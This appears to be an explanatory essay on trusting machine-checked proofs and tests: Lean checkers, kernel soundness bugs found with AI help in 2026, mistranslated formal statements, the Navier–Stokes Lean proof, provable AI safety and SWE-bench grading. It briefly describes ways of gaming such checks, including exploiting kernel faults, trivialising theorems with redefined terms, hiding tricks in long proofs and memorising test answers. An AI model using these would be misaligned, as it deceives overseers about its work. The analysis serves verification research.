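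Comparator, which the Lean FRO maintains, is meant for this job. Adamczewski and Bloom used it for FrontierMath Erdős, which asks AI systems to prove or disprove 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other models solved none. The check works as follows:

1. The model writes its proof in a container, an isolated software environment with no network access. It can do what it likes there, because only the Lean source text of the proof comes out.
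2. In a second container with a clean copy of Lean, Comparator compiles the submission and, separately, the benchmark's own copy of the statement. A sandbox restricts what the submission can write to disk while it compiles, and Comparator reaches its verdict outside the sandbox.
3. Comparator requires the submitted theorem to match the trusted statement exactly. It also compares every definition on which the statement depends, since otherwise a submission could redefine a term so that the theorem became trivial.
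4. It rejects any proof that uses an axiom beyond the standard three, which rules out both `sorry` and `native_decide`.
5. It replays the whole submission through the kernel from the beginning and ignores whatever the first compilation reported.

A user of Comparator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. Whether the Lean statement means what the mathematicians intended is a separate question. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the `apply?` bug as an example of something Comparator does not address, but going by Adamczewski and Bloom's description, Comparator should catch it. If the theorem never passed the kernel, the replay should reject it.

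SafeVerify is an older, independent tool for the same purpose. It grew out of lean4checker, which replays a file through the kernel but doesn't check that the file proves the intended theorem. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used SafeVerify to check AI answers to 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The model wrote its proof in one container, a clean copy of Lean compiled it to a binary file in a second, and SafeVerify examined that file in a third. SafeVerify compared the theorem's name and type with a trusted copy, checked the definitions and axioms, and replayed everything through a fresh kernel.

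On this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures according to SafeVerify, with a budget of $50 for each. Adamczewski then ran its submissions through Comparator, which rejected the answers to five of those conjectures because of an unusual defect in how they were written in Lean. It also accepted proofs for two others, which SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. The new total of 144 only reduced the score from 30% to 29%. But two careful checkers with the same aim disagreed on seven of the 149 conjectures that at least one of them counted as resolved, so a published result should state which checker produced it.

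### The kernel faults of 2026

Comparator and SafeVerify both replay proofs through Lean's kernel, so neither can protect against a fault in the kernel itself. Independent kernels can, because a proof that one kernel accepts and another rejects can expose a bug that neither would have revealed alone. The official kernel is written in C++, and slides from the Lean FRO (2026) list several alternatives, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean.

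In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found a series of faults in the official kernel. Patrick Hulin found the first, a missing check on one kind of definition, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A release on 22 July fixed it, and the release notes, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), describe the practical risk as small. An attacker could exploit the fault only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who can do that already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fault did not affect users of Comparator.

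On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have long believed this but never proved it. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

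De Moura's later postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the double failure to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel didn't check the types of certain arguments in some nested definitions. Nanoda did check them, but it had a flaw in how it handled a different kind of expression. The false proof was built so that the unpatched nanoda would accept the part the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

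On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the fault could be exploited even through Comparator and advises anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

The developers then reviewed the surrounding code. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists 12 changes related to the kernel. It labels five of them as fixes for soundness faults, including the two from July, and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. Two of the five faults, the Collatz fault and one not previously public, affected people who relied on Comparator without an external checker.

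OpenAI's models found three more bugs. Daniel Selsam, who works there, reported them, and the fixes appeared in Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) on 21 August. The first was in how the kernel stored the results of earlier checks on whether two expressions are equal, which could make a new result depend on the order of the checks. The second was in the kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition, which returned "no" for some malformed expressions that the kernel should have rejected. The third was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while the kernel runs, where a counter could overflow and corrupt the memory on machines with at least 18 gigabytes free. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three require a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for people compiling their own work.

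The independent checkers did not all miss the same faults:

| Fault in the official system | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing type check (Collatz) | Free of this fault, but the version of a week earlier accepted the disproof through another bug | Had the same fault |
| Stored answers about equality | Caught both known exploits | Not reported |
| Test for propositions | Accepted the false proof | Believed to be free of the fault |
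| Memory corruption | Unaffected | Not reported, though it is written in Lean |

The August release also addressed bugs in GMP, an outside library that Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers. In rare cases, bugs in GMP versions before 6.3.0 can make Lean accept incorrect results, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. Lean now requires version 6.3.0 or later and limits the size of the numbers the kernel will calculate with. The kernel also now checks some of the rules it generates for itself, which it previously accepted without checking.

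In September, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which shows an invalid Lean proof of the theorem on screen with the blue marks that normally indicate a checked proof. The company had found the underlying fault with GPT-5.6 while testing a method for reviewing code. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. It was outside the kernel, in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of strings of text, so the display could be wrong even if the kernel was correct.

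### Whether the trust has only moved

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) extend the argument to AI. They were responding to OpenAI's release in October of 722 mathematical manuscripts, of which Lean had checked 162. They conclude that automated checking "merely shifts the trust bottleneck" to complicated software. To accept one of the 162, they argue, a mathematician must trust the AI's reasoning, its translation of that reasoning into Lean, the version of Lean, the engineers who wrote Lean's kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, and the operating system. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that reading a program's source code isn't enough to justify trusting the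 program if the tools that compile it may be corrupt.

The AI's reasoning doesn't belong on this list, because if the kernel is sound, a proof that passes is valid even if the model's reasoning was nonsense. The translation matters for the theorem's statement and the definitions in it, but an error in translating the proof can only cause a rejection. The rest of the list is right, as the summer's faults show. They appeared in the kernel, in the memory manager beneath it and in an arithmetic library beneath that. DeMillo and Lipton quote Lean's home page as saying that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", a claim that is hard to defend after the events of July.

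The postmortem on the Collatz disproof describes two different bugs, so they are less accurate when they say it got past nanoda because nanoda shared Lean's blind spots. The faulty test for propositions would have been a better example, because there the same false proof passed both programs.

Their most serious worry is that a false theorem could enter a shared library unnoticed. Anything would then follow from it, and later work might rely on it for years. Kumar's result attracted attention because it settled a famous problem, but a false lemma about an obscure structure might not. Because the proof files are kept, once somebody fixes a fault in the kernel, the corrected version can recheck the whole library and reject any proof that depended on the fault, including ones nobody had suspected. Journals have no comparable way to re-examine every paper they accepted on a mistaken referee's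 advice. Rechecking does not help, however, with faults that nobody has found yet.

De Moura replies to such criticism that the code is open, so anyone can attack it, and that faults are fixed quickly once found. In the passages that skybrian quotes, he stresses that the Collatz fault was a mistake in the program, not in Lean's underlying theory. He also maintains that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, though users need current versions of both programs. For September 2026 to February 2027, the Lean FRO plans to add a single command that rechecks a project with every kernel shipped with Lean, and to include Comparator in the standard download. It also plans new kernels and more work with AI research teams that have access to next-generation models.

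How much a second kernel adds depends on how likely the claim was to be right before any check. As an invented example, suppose an AI system offers a disproof of a famous conjecture, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being genuine and a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting an unknown fault in the official kernel. If that kernel accepts the proof, the chance that it is genuine is still only about 9%. If a second, up-to-date kernel that would catch 49 out of 50 such exploits also accepts it, the chance rises to 83%. For a routine lemma with an even chance of being right and the same risk of an exploit, acceptance by the first kernel alone would give 99.8%. An adversary can target both kernels at once, as the Collatz file shows, so 49 out of 50 is optimistic if the proof's producer knows which two kernels will check it.

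More kernels also bring more disagreements that aren't bugs. Breitner runs the Kernel Arena, a public site that tests the independent kernels on the same files. Breitner and Henson (2026) discuss its early results and welcome the effort, but Breitner expects more corner cases where it is unclear whether the official kernel's behaviour is an accident of its implementation or a requirement for every checker. Until the developers settle such cases, a rejection by one kernel may be weak evidence that a proof is invalid.

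A more ambitious answer is to prove that the kernel itself is correct. The lean4lean project aims to provide a second kernel and to verify, in Lean, that it follows Lean's theory. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports a proof of correctness for only parts of the kernel, though the work had already led to one soundness bug being found and fixed. Lean4lean also had the Collatz fault, because its author had carried over the official kernel's treatment of the definitions concerned, and the verification evidently hadn't covered that code in time to catch it.

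Finishing the proof would remove most of the programming errors that caused trouble in 2026, but users would still have to trust the compiler and the hardware. The proof would also have to assume that Lean's theory is sound, which Lean cannot establish itself, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system that strong cannot prove its own consistency. The kernel faults reported in the summer of 2026 were errors in the code and did not show the theory to be unsound.

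## Whether the proved statement is the intended one

Even a faultless kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement in the file. It doesn't check whether that statement correctly translates the ordinary sentence that the person wanted proved. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example in which an AI system has to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean still accepts the proof, because there are also infinitely many primes.

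### True theorems that nobody meant

A swapped word is easy to spot, but other mistakes come from Lean's own conventions. Every function in Lean has to return a value of the right type for every input. Subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) can't return −1, so in Lean 2 − 3 = 0. Division by zero also returns 0, so 1/0 = 0. This doesn't make Lean inconsistent, because its library attaches conditions to the usual laws. For real numbers, for instance, it says that (a/b) × b = a only when b isn't zero. But anyone who reads the symbols in the ordinary way can misread a theorem. Lean accepts both of these:

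```
theorem reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
theorem hundred (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x < 1) (h₂ : 2 < x) : x = 100 := by linarith
```

The first is that the equation 1/x = 0 has a solution. It has none in school algebra, but x = 0 is a solution in Lean. The same conventions can turn a true claim into a false one. For example, "If m − n = 0, then m = n" is false in Lean's natural numbers when m is 2 and n is 3.

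The second theorem says that every number that is both less than 1 and greater than 2 equals 100. No such number exists, so the theorem has no counterexample and is true. Any other conclusion, even the Riemann hypothesis, could be proved the same way from these conditions. Neither theorem needs an unusual axiom, and Comparator would accept both if its trusted file contained the same statements.

Real mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose a competition problem is about a strictly decreasing list of positive whole numbers, and the translator represents the list as a function on all the natural numbers. This makes the list infinite, but a strictly decreasing list of positive whole numbers has to end. No list meets the assumptions, so any conclusion about such a list can be proved. One precaution is to prove in Lean that at least one object satisfies the assumptions. Here the attempt would fail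 and expose the mistake. This check wouldn't help with 1/x = 0, because that statement has no assumptions.

Mistakes that make a statement false do limited harm, because the producer fails to prove it or proves its negation, and somebody investigates. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove lead to false acceptances, and they are more common among accepted proofs than among the statements attempted, because easy statements are more likely to be proved. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formalised conjectures contain a defect that makes them easy to prove, and an AI system proves all 50 and 19 (2%) of the other 950. Then 50 of its 69 accepted proofs, or 72%, are of statements that nobody intended, although only 5% of the statements were defective and the kernel made no errors.

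### Defective statements in practice

Developers of AI provers have for years used miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems, mostly from school mathematics competitions. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared its formal statements with the English ones and found discrepancies in more than half. Their count includes simplifications as well as errors. They also tested AI systems on the whole task of reading the English, formalising it and proving the result, giving credit only if the formal statement matched the English. The best score was 40% on the original benchmark and 70% on their corrected version.

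One public collection of Lean statements for famous problems had a much worse defect in its version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluids. Users of Lean's chat forum examined this version in a thread started by Freeman (2026), *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*. The statement required a solution to last until a time T equal to infinity, but another line declared T to be a real number, and no real number is infinite. Mirek Olšák proved in a few lines that no solution could meet this condition.

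The definitions also let anyone choose the region in which the fluid had to obey the equations, including an empty region, where it obeys them automatically. Olšák used an empty region to prove that no solution ever breaks down either. The statement had offered existence and breakdown as the two possible answers, and he had refuted both without any fluid mechanics. He posted the file as a joke solution to the problem. Tomas Skrivan, who had spotted the flaws, thought whoever wrote the statement had set a default value for the region without realising that users could override it. He worried that an AI system might find such a trick and hide it in a long, impressive-looking proof.

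Jason Rute replied in Freeman's thread that people would quickly scrutinise a claimed solution to a famous problem, and that he worried more about small theorems nobody looks at. One partial remedy is to fix the statement before anyone tries to prove it. Rute favours "challenge files", which contain a theorem with its proof left blank, so that everyone tries to prove the same statement. A producer that writes both the statement and the proof can gradually change the statement to one it can prove. A fixed file prevents this, although Rute points out that the file itself may be wrong.

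The problem grows when translating a whole book, since every definition and theorem has to be right. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its system had turned 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who disputed this. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and concluded that the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained. These are forum comments on particular books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project. But Meta's system did check for faithfulness, mainly using other AI models, and those checks evidently missed many errors.

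### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known test of all this is the Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026. The equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid with viscosity ν under an external force f:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f  and  ∇ · u = 0

The first is Newton's second law for a moving piece of fluid, and the second says that the fluid neither expands nor contracts. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements, which the mathematician Charles Fefferman set out for it:

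- **A:** In unbounded space with no external force, every smooth starting flow that dies away fast enough at a distance has a solution that stays smooth for ever and has bounded energy. B is the version for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- **C:** In unbounded space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force, both dying away fast enough, for which no such solution exists. D is the periodic version.

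A and C could both be true, although they look like opposites, because A covers only fluids with no force on them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims C and D. Its fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets it moving as a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit in a finite time. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), which proposes one way to attack B, makes clear that A and B are still open. The popular summary, that the equations can "blow up", therefore holds for a fluid with a force acting on it, but nobody has shown it for a fluid without one.

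Clay's statement C explicitly allows an applied force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* nevertheless treats it as an open question whether a blow-up under such a force meets Clay's terms, and takes OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt. OpenAI wrote only that its goal was to report on the progress of its models.

The word "smooth" matters much more. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already built singularities in related equations by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows. The force on each flow was smooth, but the combined force wasn't, so their work did not meet Clay's criteria. If a translator had left "smooth" out of the condition on the force, the Lean statement would have looked almost the same but been much easier to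 prove.

OpenAI began its search on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It ran groups of AI agents on an unreleased model, asking some groups to prove A or B and others to prove C or D. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can develop a singularity with no force applied. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and had a proof about 88 hours after the search began. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean.

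Until recently, formalisation would have been the slow part. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, says that producing formal proofs used to be excruciatingly tedious, and that the simultaneous release of a Lean proof deserved more attention than it got. Because of that proof, nobody has to examine the 2.7 million messages the agents sent one another while working on the problem. A reader who wants to know whether C is true needs a sound checker (OpenAI supplies instructions for Comparator) and a correct Lean version of C.

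Someone who knows both fluid mechanics and Lean can check that version with far less work than reading the proof would take. They would confirm that the viscosity is positive, and that the force is smooth at all times, including after the singularity, and decays as Clay requires. They would also check that "solution" means what Fefferman meant, which the earlier public version got wrong, and trace every definition in the statement back to Mathlib.

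Quanta Magazine notes that people still have to make this comparison. Neither its report nor OpenAI's announcement names anyone who has. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thinks a wrongly coded statement is more likely than a bug in Lean, and adds that somebody has "presumably" checked it by now. Fefferman, who wrote Clay's text, told Quanta that he was thrilled the problem had been solved. That is encouraging, but he may not have looked at the Lean file. The files are public and have attracted enormous interest, so someone would probably have found an error as crude as an empty region within days, though a subtler one might take longer.

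NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), updated on 22 September, reports that few mathematicians think the theorem is wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that there seemed to be a consensus that the proof was correct, because the Lean code had compiled as expected. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* explains that the Clay Institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, stayed published for at least two years and gained general acceptance. The institute therefore cannot award the prize before September 2028.

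### Five derivatives where the paper has four

OpenAI also published a 166-page written proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of it with the Lean proof and found that they differ, so Lean's check does not show that the written proof is correct.

Their main example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operator N that differentiates a function along the fixed direction v = (√2 − 1, 1). The functions repeat periodically in two dimensions. The lemma says that N can be undone without losing too much control over a function F. Let ‖G‖ᵣ stand for the largest value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order r. The two versions are:

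Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

To bound m derivatives of the result, the paper needs bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean version needs m + 5, because the two proofs add up waves differently. Any such F is a sum of waves, each with a pair of whole numbers k as its frequency. Undoing N means dividing each wave by a multiple of v · k, which can be close to zero, so a wave may grow by a factor proportional to 1 + |k|. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|ᵐ. But if F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. The resulting terms have size 1/|k|³, and their sum is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a more general lemma that leaves terms of size 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative of F.

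This makes the Lean lemma weaker, since it assumes more about F to reach the same kind of conclusion. The formal proof still works, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order. The paper's version also looks right from the count of powers above, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim it is wrong, but Lean hasn't checked it.

In their second example, the Lean proof uses a different argument from the paper's. A proof of C must construct a flow that blows up and also rule out a different, well-behaved solution with the same starting flow and force. The paper rules this out by showing that two solutions must coincide. One step bounds the effect of the pressure in terms of a single quantity that measures the size of the difference between the two velocities. The corresponding Lean estimate also involves the gradient of that difference and uses a different method. Neither bound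 follows directly from the other.

Bastounis and colleagues used ChatGPT to find these discrepancies, which took about three minutes each, and then worked through them by hand. They told the model in their prompts that they suspected a mistranslation, which encourages it to report one, but the formulas they print do differ. They expect there are more cases but have not tried to count them.

The differences arose because GPT-6 Astra had to produce a proof of the final theorem that Lean would accept, but was free to change the argument. If a written step is wrong, this procedure encourages the model to replace it. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors,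 (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean file compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves it, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But the written argument has not been checked by machine, including any lemma that another mathematician might want to reuse. Bastounis and colleagues go too far in suggesting that formalisation may offer no confidence in a written proof. A formal proof that follows the same plan, with some different estimates, is decent evidence that the plan works, even if it doesn't show that each line is correct.

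The gap matters most to people who want to learn from the proof, because they have to rely on the written version. It may be a while before they can learn from it. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans", and James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from it. Whoever rewrites it for human readers will have to check the argument again, with referees helping as usual.

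### An impossibility theorem about translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they summarise as showing that faithful AI formalisation is harder than any computational problem. It starts from a made-up textbook passage whose author picks a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) from a list and defines n* as the smallest n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

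The algebra is trivial, but r may not exist. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without one. A Lean translation can still pass, because Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, much as division by zero returns 0. So r becomes 1 without an error.

A faithful translator would have to notice this, but by the theorem no algorithm can do so in every case. Polynomials with nine unknowns can encode the behaviour of any computer program, a fact connected with the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. Deciding whether n* exists is therefore as hard as deciding whether a program fails to halt on at least one input. That is harder than the halting problem, so even a machine that could solve the halting problem would sometimes fail. More complicated versions of the passage lead to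 problems of unlimited difficulty.

The proof seems correct, but it makes strong assumptions about the translator. For every polynomial in an infinite list, the translator must either give a faithful translation or state correctly that there is none. It may never answer "I don't know". The proof also assumes that the translator settles whether n* exists before translating. A human mathematician would probably instead write "assume that such an n exists" into the Lean statement, or leave the existence of n* for the author to prove. If an author defines a number without showing that it exists, a translator can identify that gap in the argument without having to fill it.

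So the theorem matters little to people reviewing one short statement. Undecidability in this sense applies to a procedure that must work for infinitely many cases, not to any single statement. The reviewers of C have one fixed text, and nothing in it depends on an unproved existence claim of this kind. The theorem matters more to the goal of building a fully automatic translator that never makes a mistake on any text.

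Their warning about scale is more practical. They report that Anthropic's recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, which nobody will read in full. Someone who wants only the famous result needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, which are very short. For a library or textbook, reading one final statement isn't enough, because people will build on every part of it.

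### Unformalised results and old ones

For each of the 162 Lean-checked manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, an expert can read the theorem and its definitions and decide whether they match the manuscript's claim. For the other 560, the expert has to follow the whole argument, and one wrong step can invalidate it. For the Lean-checked manuscripts, the comparison takes less work when the theorem is about prime numbers, because it uses Mathlib definitions that thousands of people have already relied on. A theorem about a newly invented object may need pages of new definitions, and an error in any of them can make the theorem trivial. As with Navier–Stokes, checking a theorem in Lean doesn't show that the written proof beside it is right.

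"Verified in Lean" can also cover less than a reader expects. *The Positive Defect Problem* comes with a Lean library of theorems about sequences and functions of real numbers. The paper acknowledges that nothing in the library is a fluid or a Navier–Stokes equation. The equations enter only through assumptions, some of which come from earlier literature. The paper gives the Lean name of each checked statement beside it in the text, so readers can see which statements were checked.

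Proof checkers also don't test whether a theorem is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, which was useful, but the solutions weren't new. Weil deleted his post. Formalising the ten proofs wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because Lean accepts a correct proof whether or not it is new.

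The Navier–Stokes result led to a similar dispute about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's models, and Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI benefited from their work. OpenAI denies having seen it, but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The Next Web points out that formalisation can't settle where the ideas came from. But formal proofs help establish who had a result by a certain date, and Computational Complexity describes mathematicians using Lean proofs to claim a theorem before writing it up properly.

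### A verified compression library

Software raises the same problem in a harder form, because there is often no agreed statement like Clay's to start from. In 2026, AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip in Lean and proved its central property, which is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original:

decompress(compress(x)) = x

Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the requirement that decompressing the output of `compress` gives back the original file, but they wouldn't make any file smaller. The requirement also doesn't cover files that `compress` didn't produce, such as a damaged download or a file built by an attacker. A complete specification would have to cover the file format, the handling of bad input and memory use.

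Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced the Collatz disproof to a proof of `False`, tested the library by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to make it fail. He found two faults, the first in the code that reads archive files. If an archive listed an enormous size for its contents, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. Nobody had written a specification for this code, so the fault did not contradict any theorem. The second fault could corrupt memory and was in Lean's runtime, which the proofs had assumed worked correctly.

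Both faults were outside what the theorem covered. Fuzzing found none in the code the theorem did cover, which is evidence for the proof. But a user who heard that the library was "verified" could easily have believed it was safe to open any archive with it. Fuzzing revealed the missing specification because a crash is visible even if nobody thought to rule it out.

### Proofs about the physical world

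Some researchers want to require proofs of this kind for the behaviour of AI systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue for building powerful AI systems that provably meet human requirements, and say that no other path guarantees control. Their main argument is that even a superhuman system cannot do what is mathematically impossible. They expect AI to do most of the work of finding the proofs, which is reasonable because the kernel's check doesn't depend on the prover's honesty.

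*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general scheme with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

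For example, a water tank holds 1,000 litres, and a pump adds at most 10 litres a minute. A controller reads the level once a minute and stops the pump when the reading is 980 or more. If the tank starts empty, it can't overflow, because the pump runs only when the last reading was below 980. The level therefore stays below 990 until the next reading. Lean could easily check this. But if the sensor reads 30 litres too low, the controller won't stop the pump until the true level reaches 1,010, so the tank overflows. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this tank because it assumes an accurate sensor. The theorem about numbers below 1 and above 2 is useless for much the same reason, since no number meets its assumptions.

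Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as far as the model behind it is accurate and the starting conditions have been measured well enough. No proof can establish either. He also argues that the threats people worry about most are the hardest to model. Nobody can simulate a human body in enough detail to prove that a new molecule is harmless, so nobody can prove that an AI system will never design a harmful one.

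Dalrymple and colleagues say that their guarantee is relative to the world model, so the disagreement is about how good such models can become. Dickson seems right about broad claims such as "this system will not harm people", but narrower claims are more promising. Engineers could perhaps prove that the software in a DNA synthesiser prints only sequences that carry a valid digital approval. Such a proof needs no model of the human body, but it leaves whoever grants the approvals to decide which sequences are dangerous, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the machine.

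A capable AI system is more likely than a pump to expose errors in a world model, because a pump won't search for conditions in which the sensor fails. The proof rules out only the harm that the model predicts, so a system that pursues a goal within the proved limits may end up favouring actions whose harm the model misses, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Years of accurate predictions about ordinary operation would therefore be weak evidence that the model is accurate for the actions such a system chooses.

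## Code checked by running tests

Very little software comes with a proof. Developers mostly check code by running it. A *test suite* is a set of inputs with expected results. A test runner feeds each input to the code, compares the result with the expected one and reports any difference. The suite covers a sample of the possible inputs, so a pass shows only that the code is right on that sample.

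This short Python function should return `True` for leap years and `False` for all others. Four tests follow it:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(1996) == True
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

The sign `%` gives the remainder after division, and `assert` stops with an error if the statement after it is false. All four tests pass and together they run every line of the function, a common measure of how thorough tests are, but the function is wrong. A year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 wasn't one and 2100 won't be, yet the function returns `True` for both. The tests miss this error because the only century year they include is 2000, which is divisible by 400.

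A developer could test this function on every year from 1 to 9999 in a fraction of a second. Such exhaustive testing is rarely possible. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years.

### The rule of three

If the test inputs are a random sample, a run without failures limits how often the program can be wrong. Suppose it fails on a fraction q of inputs. Then n independent random inputs all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of

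(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. If 3,000 random tests all pass, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A program that fails more often than that would pass all 3,000 tests less than one time in twenty.

The leap-year function fails on 3 years in every 400. By the rule of three, it should pass all its tests about 5% of the time when tested on 400 random years, and direct calculation gives 4.9%.

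A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high, since a program that handles a million requests a day could then fail a thousand times a day. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million takes 3 million tests.

The bound holds only if the test inputs resemble the inputs in real use. A clinic that runs `is_leap` on its patients' birth years will never enter 1900, so for the clinic the failure rate is zero. An archive of old newspapers will soon enter 1900, and tests on the clinic's data would not have revealed the failure.

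The producer also mustn't know the inputs in advance, because a program that stores the 3,000 expected answers and returns zero for everything else would pass every test. Even with secret inputs, the bound applies only to a single program, not to one that happens to pass after many attempts.

Few real test suites meet these conditions. Developers usually pick inputs by hand, often where they suspect the code might fail. That can work much better than random sampling, and a good tester would try 1900 almost immediately. But passing hand-picked tests, however many, doesn't establish a bound on the failure rate.

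### A SWE-bench task from issue to verdict

SWE-bench, the best-known test-based benchmark for AI programmers, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an *issue* (a report of a problem) that the project's developers later resolved with a *pull request* (a proposed change to the code). One task, from the algebra library SymPy, concerns a function that should find every whole number x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but the function omitted it.

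The task runs as follows:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. As Epoch AI puts it, this is what a maintainer of the project would see. The model does not see the tests.
2. The model edits the code and submits a *patch*, which is a list of its changes.
3. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second passes on the old code and should still pass, which helps to catch damage to other features.
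4. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

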